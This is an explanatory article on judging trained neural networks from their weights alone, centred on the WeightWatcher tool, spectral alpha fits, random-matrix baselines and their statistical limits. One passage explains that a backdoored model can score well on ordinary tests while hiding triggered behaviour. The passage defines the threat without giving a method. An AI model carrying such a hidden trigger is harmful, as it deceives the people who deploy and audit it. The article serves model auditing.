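# Auditing a Trained Model from Its Weights Alone: WeightWatcher and the Limits of Weight-Only Diagnostics

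## What does it mean to judge a model from its weights alone?

A weight-only diagnostic is a measurement computed from a trained neural network's weights, the numbers stored in the model, without running the network on any input. It is of most interest to people working with a model that someone else trained. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights online, gets large files of numbers and enough code to run the model. The download usually leaves out the developer's training and test data and most details of the training process. The question is how much that person can learn about the model's quality from the files alone.

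Many companies are now in this position. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of the US House's Homeland Security Committee (2026) and Select Committee on China published a joint report, which found that American firms adopt Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. IANS (2026), in *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, cites the report's figures that Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, each costing it at least $5,000 in computing and operation. Neither company had a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer, so neither could oblige a supplier to hand over training records.

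Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, counted 2.04 billion cumulative downloads of the leading open language models by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. Automated systems that repeatedly download the same files inflate this count.

### Why people hold weights without data

Developers now disclose less about their training data. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on what they disclose, found that developers of open-weight models still score higher on average than developers of closed models, but that high-profile open-weight developers are "quite opaque".

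Part of the reason is legal. The Open Source Initiative, in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, points out that laws that allow training on some data often restrict sharing it, and gives medical AI as an example. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, add that publishing a dataset lets anyone search it for copyrighted or personal material, which raises the developer's risk of a lawsuit. Owners of proprietary data are also unlikely to agree to its publication.

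Another part is the ordinary division of labour. In *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, a large-scale test of weight-only scores, Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021) expected that as machine learning became an industry, some groups would gather data, others would build models and others would use them. The users may not know which model they have. Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding platform, built its Composer 2 model on a base from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and according to IANS this became public only after an independent developer identified the base.

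Zingg and colleagues conclude that even when a model is fully open, with its training data published, users have to trust the developer's word that the weights came from that data. Training at the largest scale does not give the same weights twice, even from the same data and code, and few organisations could afford to repeat it.

### Layers, weight matrices and the spectrum

A neural network transforms its input through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of learned numbers, called its weight matrix W, and passes the result on after some simple further step. Developers adjust the entries of these matrices until the network's outputs on a set of examples, the training data, come close to the desired ones. A network can do perfectly on its training data by memorising them, so developers keep back other examples as test data. Accuracy on the test data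 is the usual estimate of generalization, which is how well the network performs on data it was not trained on.

A matrix stretches some inputs more than others, and its singular values measure how much. Take the 2-by-2 matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves the input (1, −1) unchanged. It stretches inputs in every other direction by a factor between 1 and 3, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Their squares, 9 and 1, are the eigenvalues of W-transpose times W, which has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector whose direction it does not change. The set of these squared singular values is called the spectrum of the layer.

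Flipping the sign of one entry gives a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (−1, 2). The entries keep their magnitudes, so their squares still add up to 10. The new matrix stretches every input by the same factor, the square root of 5 or about 2.24, and its spectrum is 5 and 5. A measure of overall size is the same for both matrices, but the spectrum shows that one direction dominates in the original and none does in the new one. The diagnostics that follow assume that training produces this kind of lopsidedness, and that its form carries information about how well the training went.

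Real layers are much bigger. GPT, an early OpenAI language model, has matrices of 2,304 by 768 (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2020, preprint). Each has about 1.77 million entries and a spectrum of 768 eigenvalues, which an analyst would draw as a histogram.

### Comparing two rankings

Researchers usually test a weight-only score by checking whether it ranks a group of models in the same order as their test accuracy does. The five models below are invented, and a lower score is supposed to mean a better model.

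| Model | Score | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | 80% |
| B | 2.6 | 78% |
| C | 2.4 | 75% |
| D | 3.0 | 73% |
| E | 3.5 | 70% |

The score ranks the models A, C, B, D, E, which differs from the correct order only in putting C ahead of B. A rank correlation measures how closely two orders agree, from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). Kendall's tau counts pairs. Five models make ten pairs, and the score ranks nine of them correctly and one incorrectly, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Spearman's rho uses the differences in rank. B and C are each one place off, so the squared differences add up to 2, and rho is 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9.

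Correlating the raw score with accuracy, without first reversing it so that higher means better, gives −0.8 and −0.9 for the same data. Published results often take this form, in which case a strongly negative correlation means that the score tracks accuracy well.

Rank correlations can also make a score look better than it is when there are few models. There are 120 ways to order five models, so a worthless score has one chance in 120 of getting the order exactly right, and a researcher who tries several scores has more chances. Martin and colleagues report a tau of −1.0 for all four of their scores on five ResNet image models. That is a good result, but five models are limited evidence on their own, and the four scores are not independent tests because they all come from the same spectra.

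A rank correlation also doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between models. If model E had an accuracy of 10% instead of 70%, neither tau nor rho would change.

### Three kinds of access

An outsider may only be able to send a model inputs and read its outputs, as a customer of a closed chatbot does. Zingg and colleagues list the checks available to them: observing how the model responds to prompts, comparing its behaviour with a known model's to catch a silent substitution, and rerunning public benchmarks.

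Someone with the weights and a large enough computer can run the model on inputs they choose. They can do everything a customer can and much more, such as recording the values that pass between layers or training the model further. Airbnb is in this position, since it runs its customised models on servers in the United States.

The remaining option, and the only one that is weight-only, is to compute statistics from the weights without running the model. Security researchers often classify methods differently. Zingg and colleagues, for instance, group weight statistics with "activation- or gradient-based probing", which examines the network's internal values while it processes an input. Those values depend on the input, so an auditor who chooses inputs badly can miss the problem. A layer's spectrum is computed from its weights alone, so it doesn't depend on that choice.

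Someone who has downloaded a model can run it as well as inspect its weights, so there needs to be a reason to judge it from the weights alone. Charles Martin, lead author of the 2021 study, gave several in an interview on Practical AI's *Evaluating models without test data*. A model that writes text has no test set in the usual sense, because somebody has to read the output and judge it. Trying out a new search engine on live customers is expensive. There are also too many models to choose from. Martin spoke of more than 50,000 on Hugging Face, and Longpre and colleagues put the number above two million by 2025.

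Public benchmarks are an imperfect way to judge a downloaded model, because its training data may have included the test questions. *Instella* (2025), a paper on a family of fully open language models, explains that this contamination is hard to audit when the training data are undisclosed.

Even so, reading a model's weights is no better than running the model when running it is practical. If someone who downloads a model tests it on 400 fresh, labelled examples of their task, and its true accuracy on that task is 80%, the measured accuracy will usually be within four percentage points of the true figure. No weight-only score gives such a direct estimate, so these scores are best suited to cases where such examples are missing or costly, or to use as an extra check alongside ordinary testing.

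### Three questions an auditor may ask

"Is this model any good?" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for weight-only methods is different for each.

An auditor may want to know which of several models is better. Most of the published evidence on spectral scores concerns this question, and rank correlation is the natural way to measure how well the scores order the models. The evidence is most favourable when the models are closely related. Martin and colleagues advise that their scores be "used with caution when comparing models with very different architectures" (the arrangement and type of a network's layers). Someone choosing between unrelated models from different companies therefore has less reason to trust the scores than someone choosing between sizes of the same model.

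Judging how good a single model is on its own is harder. In the invented table, model B's score of 2.6 means nothing without the other four scores. Judging the model from that score alone would require a threshold that holds across models or a formula that converts scores into accuracies, and a high rank correlation provides neither. In their 2021 study, Martin and colleagues wrote, "We do not aim to evaluate a single model", although they did use their scores to look for faulty layers within a model.

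Whether a model does anything harmful is a separate question from both. It is also closer to what worried the House chairs, who found that Chinese models' behaviour and security properties can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". A backdoor, for example, is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. On ordinary test data without the trigger, a model with a backdoor can be as accurate as a clean one, and then even a score that predicted test accuracy perfectly would not reveal the backdoor. A good quality score is therefore no evidence that a model is safe. Some researchers look for backdoors in weights, but they use methods built for that purpose.

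### Worst-case theory and practice

According to Martin and colleagues, practitioners and theorists commonly believe that one can say "absolutely nothing" about a model's quality without training or test data. They granted that this "may be true in worst-case theory". For example, a network that tells cats from dogs with 90% accuracy would get only 10% on a second test set with the two labels swapped, even though its weights are the same. So no formula that takes only the weights can return the right accuracy for every conceivable test.

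They answered that people do not use models in the worst case. Developers train similar architectures by similar procedures and test them on data that resemble the training data. Within that narrower range, good training might leave regular patterns in the weights. The training data can affect a finished network's behaviour only through the changes training made to its weights and other stored numbers, so the weights are a reasonable place to look.

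This is an empirical claim, which Martin and colleagues tested in a 2021 study. They computed scores for hundreds of public models, mostly image and text models, and compared them with accuracies others had already reported. Earlier work had supplied the theory and one of the scores, and had found that this score tracked reported accuracies in a smaller set of models. The claim depends on regularities that may not hold for a model from an unusual training process or from a developer who means to deceive.

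They ran the computations with WeightWatcher, an open-source program by Charles Martin, a consultant who trained as a theoretical physicist. His firm, Calculation Consulting, released the first version in November 2018 as *Weight Watcher*.

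## How does WeightWatcher turn weights into scores?

WeightWatcher computes several scores from the spectrum of each layer and averages them over the layers of a model. A few lines of Python produce a table with one row per layer and a short summary for the whole model. The best-known score is alpha, which describes how quickly a layer's eigenvalues become rarer as they get larger. Most of the other scores measure how large the weights are, or combine that size with alpha.

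### From a layer to its spectrum

For an ordinary layer, the program takes the weight matrix as stored. It ignores the biases, the constants that the layer adds after multiplying. If N is the longer side of the matrix and M the shorter side, the matrix has M eigenvalues and an aspect ratio Q = N/M of at least 1. According to the WeightWatcher documentation, the fit for alpha needs at least 50 eigenvalues to make sense, and the program skips smaller matrices by default.

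Convolutional layers, which are common in image models, need an extra step because their weights don't form a single matrix. These layers slide small grids of weights, often 3 by 3, across an image. The image arrives as a stack of channels (at the start, its red, green and blue parts), and the layer has a separate grid for every pair of input and output channels. A layer with 64 input channels and 128 output channels therefore has a 3 × 3 × 64 × 128 block of weights.

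Martin and colleagues considered three ways to turn such a block into matrices. Taking one slice for each position in the grid gives nine matrices of 128 by 64. Stacking the slices gives one matrix of 1,152 by 64, but they found this choice ambiguous. A Fourier transform of the grids is mathematically sound but slow. They chose the slices because they needed thousands of runs, and this method was the fastest and the easiest to reproduce. The version of the program they used, 0.2.7, gave each slice its own spectrum of 64 eigenvalues. Since version 0.4, the program has pooled the eigenvalues from all the slices into one spectrum per layer, which gives 576 eigenvalues for this block.

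The program finds the singular values of each matrix and squares them. Some formulas also divide the squares by N. This rescales the whole spectrum without changing its shape, so alpha stays the same but measures of size change. Martin and colleagues left most matrices at their stored scale, because developers usually scale the initial random weights to suit the size of the layer. They rescaled only the convolutional slices, to match the scale of the other layers.

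This approach works less well for embedding layers, which turn each word into a list of numbers and often lack the usual scaling. In OpenAI's GPT, the largest eigenvalue is between 10 and 100 in most layers but around 100,000 in the first embedding layer. One such layer can noticeably shift a model's average size score.

### Fitting alpha

In a trained layer, most eigenvalues usually lie in a broad hump, and the rest trail off to the right. WeightWatcher fits a power law to this tail, which means it models the density of eigenvalues at λ as proportional to λ^(−α). If α is 2, eigenvalues near 20 are a quarter as dense as eigenvalues near 10, and if α is 4, they are a sixteenth as dense. A smaller α means a heavier tail, with more very large eigenvalues. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line with a slope of −α.

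The fitting method comes from statistics. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) presented it in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* as a replacement for drawing a best-fit line through a logarithmic plot, which can give badly wrong exponents. For a tail that starts at a cut-off λmin and contains n eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, the estimate is

α = 1 + n / [ln(λ₁/λmin) + ln(λ₂/λmin) + … + ln(λₙ/λmin)]

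This is the maximum likelihood estimate, the exponent under which the observed eigenvalues would be most probable. Eigenvalues far above the cut-off increase the sum of logarithms, which lowers alpha.

Suppose a tail contains the eigenvalues 1, 1.5, 2, 4 and 10, and the cut-off is 1. Their natural logarithms are 0, 0.41, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, which add up to 4.79. Alpha is then 1 + 5/4.79 = 2.04. With a cut-off of 2, only 2, 4 and 10 remain. Dividing them by 2 gives 1, 2 and 5, whose logarithms add up to 2.30, so alpha is 1 + 3/2.30 = 2.30.

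The result depends on where the tail starts, so WeightWatcher tries a range of cut-offs. For each cut-off λmin, it compares the share of tail eigenvalues at or below each value λ with the share the fitted power law predicts, 1 − (λ/λmin)^(1−α). The largest gap between the two shares is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance. WeightWatcher keeps the cut-off with the smallest KS distance and the corresponding alpha.

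| Cut-off | Eigenvalues in the tail | Alpha | KS distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.04 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 2.26 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.30 | 0.33 |

Here the program would choose a cut-off of 1. The shorter tails do worse partly because they have too few points to follow a smooth curve closely. In a real layer, with tens or hundreds of eigenvalues in the tail, the shape of the spectrum matters more. *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (Martin and Mahoney, 2021) shows a nearly ideal case from the image model VGG16. The best cut-off for its third fully connected layer lies near the peak of the spectrum, and the fit gradually worsens as the cut-off increases from there.

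### The other scores

The other scores need little more than the list of eigenvalues. The table below treats the five values in the example as a layer's entire spectrum. Its last column gives the same scores after every weight is multiplied by ten, which multiplies every eigenvalue by 100. Logarithms are to base 10.

| Score | Formula for one layer | Example | Eigenvalues × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
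| Alpha | fitted exponent α | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| Log spectral norm | log λmax | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Log Frobenius norm | log (λ₁ + … + λ_M) | 1.27 | 3.27 |
| Weighted alpha | α × log λmax | 2.04 | 6.13 |
| Log alpha-norm | log (λ₁^α + … + λ_M^α) | 2.13 | 6.22 |
| Stable rank | (λ₁ + … + λ_M) / λmax | 1.85 | 1.85 |

The spectral norm of a matrix is its largest singular value, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. WeightWatcher uses the squares of both, which are the largest eigenvalue and the sum of all the eigenvalues. These measure scale, while alpha measures shape. Stable rank is about 1 when one direction dominates the matrix and equals M when all directions count equally. The documentation lists it among the scale measures, although rescaling the weights doesn't change it.

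Weighted alpha and the log alpha-norm both combine shape and scale. The log alpha-norm raises each eigenvalue to the power alpha before adding them up, so the largest eigenvalue dominates the sum. If that eigenvalue were the only term, the result would be α × log λmax, which is weighted alpha. The two scores are therefore often close, as they are here (2.04 and 2.13).

Lower is supposed to be better for both alpha and weighted alpha, but a worse alpha improves weighted alpha when a layer's weights are so small that its largest eigenvalue is below 1. For example, if the largest eigenvalue is 0.1, its base-10 logarithm is −1, so an alpha of 2 contributes −2 to the score and an alpha of 4 contributes −4.

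A model's score is the plain average of its layers' scores. The logarithms come from an older idea in learning theory, that a network's complexity grows with the product of its layers' norms. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and dividing by the number of layers stops deeper networks from scoring higher merely because they have more layers.

The documentation's example loads the image model VGG19 and reports an average alpha of 3.06, an average log spectral norm of 0.89 and a weighted alpha of 2.78. The weighted alpha differs from the product of the two averages, 2.72, because WeightWatcher multiplies alpha by the log spectral norm within each layer before averaging. This difference means that alpha and the largest eigenvalue vary together across layers.

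Martin and Mahoney also used two simpler scores, the unweighted average alpha and the average KS distance. They used the KS distance on the view that a good power-law fit might itself be a sign of a good layer. They excluded layers with an alpha of 8 or more from the average alpha, because such a value means either that the fit is poor or that the layer looks random. If three layers have alphas of 3, 3 and 9, excluding the last lowers the average from 5 to 3. This makes the model look healthier, even though the excluded layer may be the faulty one.

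### The random baseline

An analyst who wants to know what training has done to a layer needs to know what its spectrum would look like without training. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the answer for a large matrix of independent random entries. If the entries have mean zero and variance σ², and the eigenvalues have been divided by N, the density of eigenvalues approaches

ρ(λ) = Q / (2πσ²) × √[(λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)] / λ

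between the two edges

λ₋ = σ²(1 − 1/√Q)² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + 1/√Q)²

and is zero outside them. The law has no long tail. It has sharp edges, whose positions depend only on the variance of the entries and the shape of the matrix.

| Matrix | Aspect ratio Q | Lower edge | Upper edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2,304 by 768 (GPT) | 3 | 0.18 | 2.49 |
| 512 by 100 | 5.12 | 0.31 | 2.08 |

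These edges assume entries with a variance of 1. In a finite matrix, the largest eigenvalue varies slightly around the upper edge. *SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025), a theoretical paper on WeightWatcher's scores, puts this variation on the order of M^(−2/3), or roughly 0.01 for the GPT matrix. An eigenvalue clearly beyond that margin is a spike, and random entries of the usual kind would almost never produce one. Martin and Hinrichs take spikes in a trained layer as a sign that the layer has learned something that generalizes.

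### Shuffling a layer to find traps

A large eigenvalue can arise because training arranged many ordinary entries into a pattern, so that they all stretch the same direction, or because a few entries are very large. To distinguish the two, WeightWatcher randomly shuffles the entries of the matrix, which destroys any pattern but keeps every value. It then computes the spectrum of the shuffled matrix, chooses the variance σ² for which the Marchenko–Pastur law best matches the bulk of that spectrum, and looks for eigenvalues well above the law's upper edge, which are called correlation traps.

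A very large entry or a non-zero average can produce a trap that survives shuffling. The GPT matrix has 2,304 rows and entries of typical size 1. If one entry is replaced with 100, the matrix must have an eigenvalue of at least 100²/2,304, or about 4.3, wherever shuffling puts that entry. This is well above the upper edge for this shape, which is 2.49. If the entries instead average 0.1 rather than 0, shuffling preserves that average, which produces an eigenvalue of about 768 × 0.1² = 7.7.

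Spikes and traps are both eigenvalues beyond the random range, but they have opposite meanings in WeightWatcher's output. The program counts spikes in the original matrix and traps in the shuffled one. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) link traps to overfitting, in which a model fits its training data at the expense of new data. They supplement the automatic count by comparing the shuffled spectrum statistically with the Marchenko–Pastur curve and by inspecting the graph.

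### How the tool reads alpha

WeightWatcher's developers sort layers into ranges of alpha. The boundaries below follow Martin and Hinrichs, and the interpretations follow Prakash and Martin.

| Alpha | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | The layer has overfitted its training data |
| 2 to about 6 | The layer is healthy, and best near 2 |
| Above about 6 | The layer is undertrained and close to random |

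The ideal value of 2 comes from a theory that borrows from physics. Prakash and Martin call 2 a hard cut-off, but say that the upper boundary, which they put at 5 to 6, is looser because it can depend on a layer's aspect ratio. The documentation is more cautious about high values, and advises users to discard alphas above 8 as spurious and to look at the graph of the spectrum before deciding that a layer is undertrained.

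These ranges are rules of thumb, and the developers' own surveys differ on how often alpha falls below 2. Martin and colleagues fitted nearly 10,000 matrices from hundreds of public models and found alpha between 2 and 4 in 70–80% of cases and below 2 in another 10–20%. A strict reading would class that 10–20% as coming from overfitted layers, even though the models are widely used. Martin and Hinrichs write that values below 2 are rare in the best public models, and that 80–90% of layers fall between 2 and 6. The results may differ because the surveys covered different models or because the program changed between them. Either way, an alpha of 1.9 in a single layer is weak evidence of a problem.

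### Random error in alpha

The standard error of a fitted alpha is approximately (α − 1)/√n. In the five-eigenvalue example, this is 1.04/√5, or 0.47, so the fit cannot distinguish 2.04 from 2.30 or show whether the true exponent is above or below 2. With 100 eigenvalues in the tail, the standard error is 0.1 for an alpha of 2, 0.2 for an alpha of 3 and 0.7 for an alpha of 8.

The standard error is a rough guide because its formula assumes that the eigenvalues are independent and that the analyst fixed the cut-off in advance. In fact, the eigenvalues of a matrix tend to be spaced apart, so they are not independent, and the program chooses the cut-off from the same data.

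Averaging over layers reduces random error. If the estimates for 50 layers each have a standard error of 0.2, and their errors are unrelated, the standard error of the average is about 0.03. This is one reason to trust a comparison of whole models more than a judgment about one layer. Averaging does not reduce errors that shift every layer's estimate in the same direction.

### Steep tails and uncertain cut-offs

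Martin and colleagues found that the method works very well for alphas between 2 and 4 and is less precise outside that range, especially above it. Precision drops at high alphas because steep tails span a narrow range of eigenvalues. In a power law with n values in the tail, the largest is typically about n^(1/(α−1)) times the cut-off. A tail of 100 eigenvalues therefore covers a factor of about 100 if alpha is 2, 10 if alpha is 3, and only 2.5 if alpha is 6. Over such a narrow range, many falling curves look straight on a logarithmic plot.

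Martin and Mahoney call power-law fitting "very finicky" and quote the physicist Didier Sornette's rule that a power law is meaningful if it holds over at least two or three factors of ten. Few layers can meet that standard. At an alpha of 3, a tail would need about 10,000 eigenvalues to cover two factors of ten, but the matrices in LLaMA-7B, an open-weight language model from Meta, have only 4,096 each. An alpha of 3 or more is usually better treated as a measure of how steeply a spectrum falls than as proof that it follows a power law.

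The choice of cut-off adds further uncertainty. If the cut-off is too far to the right, the fit covers only the last part of the tail and alpha comes out too large. Martin and Hinrichs show a layer of VGG19 where two cut-offs have almost the same KS distance, but one gives a good fit and the other a bad one. They say such near-ties are not uncommon. A small change in the weights could then make the program switch cut-offs, causing a jump in alpha even though the spectrum has hardly changed.

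Martin and Mahoney give examples of worse fits, from models released for a 2020 contest on predicting generalization. In one layer the tail broke off early, so the program put the cut-off far to the right. A wide range of large cut-offs fitted about equally badly, so the graph of KS distance had no clear minimum. A user who reads only the summary would not see this, so the documentation recommends plotting the fits.

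Statisticians have also criticized the method itself. Corral, Deluca and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2012), in *A practical recipe to fit discrete power-law distributions*, cite earlier work showing that it can reject a power law even for data simulated from one, so a poor fit is not conclusive evidence against a power law. Martin and Hinrichs mention another group that found no power laws in trained weights, and suggest that the group had not estimated the cut-off and the exponent together. If so, whether an analyst finds a power-law tail in a layer depends partly on the fitting method.

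### The effect of a matrix's shape

Alpha also depends on a matrix's proportions, regardless of what the layer has learned. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, the largest eigenvalue of an untrained 512-by-100 matrix is less than seven times its smallest, while the eigenvalues of an untrained square matrix range from nearly 0 to 4. The elongated matrix has a narrower spectrum, so its tail looks steeper and its alpha is higher.

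Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, tested this on two image networks, ResNet-34 and VGG19, with random weights and no training. Some layers received much higher alphas than others, although all were equally untrained. Widening the networks made the final layer's matrix more elongated, and the layer's alpha rose. They found a related error in a ResNet-34 and a VGG16 trained to sort images into 100 categories. The final layers had 512-by-100 matrices, and their alphas wrongly suggested poor training.

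To fix this, they cut every matrix into overlapping blocks of the same proportions, pool the blocks' eigenvalues and fit alpha to the result. With this change, the untrained layers received nearly identical alphas.

The corrected alphas also worked better in practice. One test used a training method that takes larger steps in layers with a high alpha. Extending the method to elongated layers reduced VGG19's accuracy from 74.19% to 73.22% with ordinary alphas, but did not reduce it with corrected ones. Another test removed 80% of LLaMA-7B's weights, using alpha to decide how many each layer should lose. The corrected alphas reduced the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 96.0 to 79.4. But this result depended on the size of the blocks. With 500-by-500 blocks, perplexity ranged from 88 to 99 depending on the number of blocks, so the correction sometimes gave no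 improvement.

Hu and colleagues fitted alpha with the Hill estimator, which differs slightly from WeightWatcher's method. The Hill estimator compares a preset number of the largest eigenvalues with the next largest. In the five-eigenvalue example, using the top four gives 1 + 4/4.79 = 1.84 instead of 2.04. The bias they found may therefore not be exactly the same size in WeightWatcher.

The problem itself also arises with WeightWatcher's kind of fit. Martin and Hinrichs applied this kind of fit to simulated matrices whose entries came from power laws with known exponents. Where theory predicts alphas between 2 and 3, the fitted values depended strongly on the matrix's aspect ratio. For lighter-tailed entries, the fitted values levelled off at a value set by that ratio. Martin and Hinrichs warn that the fit may overestimate alpha.

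Much of this bias cancels out when comparing two models with identical architectures, because each layer in one has a counterpart of the same shape in the other. The bias remains when comparing models with differently shaped layers or different layers of one model, so an auditor who searches a single model for its worst layer may find its most elongated one instead.

### Other curves that might fit

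A straight line on a logarithmic plot does not prove that a spectrum follows a power law, because other distributions can look much the same over a limited range. Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, fitted three kinds of curve to the spectra of language models. In each, the density at λ above the cut-off is proportional to one of these expressions:

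- power law: λ^(−α)
- exponential: e^(−cλ)
- exponentially truncated power law: λ^(−β) × e^(−cλ)

The truncated power law follows an ordinary one at first and then falls away faster. This suits real layers because a finite matrix cannot have an infinite tail. Yang and colleagues found it was often hard to predict which curve would fit a given layer best. The truncated version was comparatively robust for models that were not well trained, where ordinary fits tend to fail. They placed its cut-off at the peak of the spectrum, which was faster and gave more stable results than searching for the smallest KS distance.

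WeightWatcher offers optional truncated fits, which produce an exponent β and a rate c. The exponential factor accounts for some of the decline that an ordinary fit would attribute to alpha, so β tends to be smaller than the same layer's alpha. An auditor should not compare β with alpha, or apply the thresholds of 2 and 6 to a truncated fit without checking that they still make sense.

A more recent proposal, *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (Ding, 2026), instead fits a Weibull distribution to the sizes of the individual weights in a matrix, ignoring their signs and leaving out the largest and smallest 10%. In this distribution, the share of weights smaller than x is 1 − e^(−(x/s)^k), where s describes the typical size of the weights and k describes the shape of their distribution. Normally distributed random weights, the usual starting point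 for training, give a k of about 1.20.

Ding applied this to 12 language models from seven families. In the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately, the typical k after training was between 1.186 and 1.204, almost exactly the value for random weights. The matrices that control which words attend to which had k values further from that of random weights. Ding does not present k or s as a predictor of performance.

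The Weibull fit describes the sizes of a weight matrix's entries, while the power law describes its spectrum. Shuffling the entries doesn't change their sizes, so k stays the same, but it destroys the patterns that give a trained layer's spectrum its heavy tail. A layer can therefore have a normal k and a very unusual alpha. One advantage of Ding's approach is that an untrained layer gives a definite reference value for k, whereas alpha has none because the Marchenko–Pastur spectrum of an untrained layer has no power-law tail to fit.

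### Differences between versions

The large 2021 study used WeightWatcher version 0.2.7, while Prakash and Martin used 0.7.5.5. Both versions use the same basic method for models without convolutional layers. For image models, how the program treats slices changes the average in two ways.

The first is how much each layer affects the average. VGG16 has 13 convolutional layers with 3-by-3 grids and three ordinary layers. Version 0.2.7 counts each slice separately, so the convolutional layers supply 117 of the model's 120 matrices, if the program skips none. After the slices are pooled, the convolutional layers supply 13 of 16 spectra, so the three ordinary layers affect the average much more.

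Pooling can also change a convolutional layer's own alpha. If one slice has much larger eigenvalues than the other eight, it provides most of the pooled tail, and the layer's alpha mostly reflects that slice. In version 0.2.7, that slice would have counted for only a ninth of the layer's contribution.

Default settings have also changed. The documentation for WeightWatcher 0.5 shows no minimum number of eigenvalues, while later documentation shows a minimum of 50. According to WeightWatcher's *Releases* page, version 0.5.5 added an experimental option meant to correct spuriously large alphas, so two people can get different scores for the same file if only one of them turns it on.

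Users can restore the old treatment of slices by setting pool=False, called ww2x=True in earlier versions. To compare a new image model with the figures in the 2021 study, they need to either use this setting or rescore the older models with the current version. According to pepy.tech, the latest version is 0.7.7, from February 2026, but 0.7.5.5 accounted for 85% of downloads over the most recent quarter.

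## Why might the spectrum of the weights reflect how well a model performs?

A score can track accuracy in one collection of models by coincidence, so we need a reason to expect the same in others. WeightWatcher's scores come from heavy-tailed self-regularization (HTSR), a theory Martin and Mahoney based on patterns in trained networks. HTSR describes how a layer's spectrum changes as the layer learns, but it does not derive the spectrum's connection to accuracy. Martin has since tried to derive that connection from statistical physics, first with Hinrichs in SETOL (the semi-empirical theory of learning) and then in *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (Martin, 2026). *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from Bayesian statistics and arrives at a different score.

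### From random weights to a heavy tail

Before training, a layer's weights are random and its spectrum follows the Marchenko–Pastur law. HTSR sorts layers into phases by how far their spectra depart from that law. The table follows Martin and Hinrichs.

| Phase | Spectrum | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | Marchenko–Pastur | no fit |
| Bulk plus spikes | Marchenko–Pastur with a few larger eigenvalues | no fit |
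| Weakly heavy-tailed | steep power-law tail | above 6 |
| Heavy-tailed | power-law tail | 2 to 6 |
| Very heavy-tailed | power-law tail, sometimes truncated | 1 to 2 |
| Rank collapse | some eigenvalues at zero | no fit |

Training usually moves a layer down the table. According to HTSR, a good layer ends up in the heavy-tailed phase, ideally with an alpha near 2. Rank collapse is a separate failure in which a layer maps some input directions to zero. A random non-square matrix has no zero eigenvalues, so zero eigenvalues in a non-square layer suggest that training went wrong.

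HTSR's central conjecture is that the tail comes from correlations the layer has learned from its data. A tail can form this way without any unusual weights. Suppose we take a random matrix of GPT's shape, 2,304 by 768, with entries of typical size 1. We give each row and column a plus or minus sign, then add 0.1 to every entry whose two signs agree and subtract 0.1 from the rest. A histogram of the weights would look almost the same, but these small changes all stretch the same direction. The pattern on its own has an eigenvalue of about 7.7, three times the upper edge of the random range, so it makes a spike in the spectrum. Many patterns of different strengths would make spikes at many eigenvalues, which could merge into a tail.

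The boundaries between the phases come from a comparison with very large matrices whose entries are independent and have a density that falls as x^(−μ−1). The eigenvalues of such a matrix also follow a power law, with α = μ/2 + 1. When μ is below 2, the entries have infinite variance and α is below 2. The next boundary, at μ = 4, would give an α of 3, but fitted values of α run higher in finite matrices, so Martin and Hinrichs put it at 6.

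Trained weights are less extreme than the entries of these matrices. Martin and Hinrichs find that they nearly always fit a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall exponentially, and in Ding's results for language models, many are closer to a normal distribution. HTSR therefore relies on an analogy, treating a matrix with correlated, ordinary entries as if it had independent, extreme ones, because the two have similar spectra. Martin and Hinrichs acknowledge that nobody knows what spectrum a strongly correlated weight matrix should have in theory.

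Even if the conjecture is right about where the tail comes from, a network can learn correlations that don't help it with new data. Showing that a layer has learned something useful therefore requires a separate argument.

### Other sources of heavy tails

The tail may also have causes other than learning. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, compared several.

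Noise in the training algorithm can also produce heavy tails. Networks learn from small random batches of examples, so each update partly multiplies the weights by random factors. Suppose a number is multiplied at each step by either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal chance, and then nudged slightly to keep it away from zero. One step of each kind multiplies it by 0.75, so it usually shrinks. But about once in 1,024 tries it gets ten increases in a row, which multiply it by 58. Over a long run, its large values follow a power law. Hodgkinson and Mahoney argued in 2020 that stochastic training can produce heavy tails in this way, which doesn't depend on whether the network is learning anything useful.

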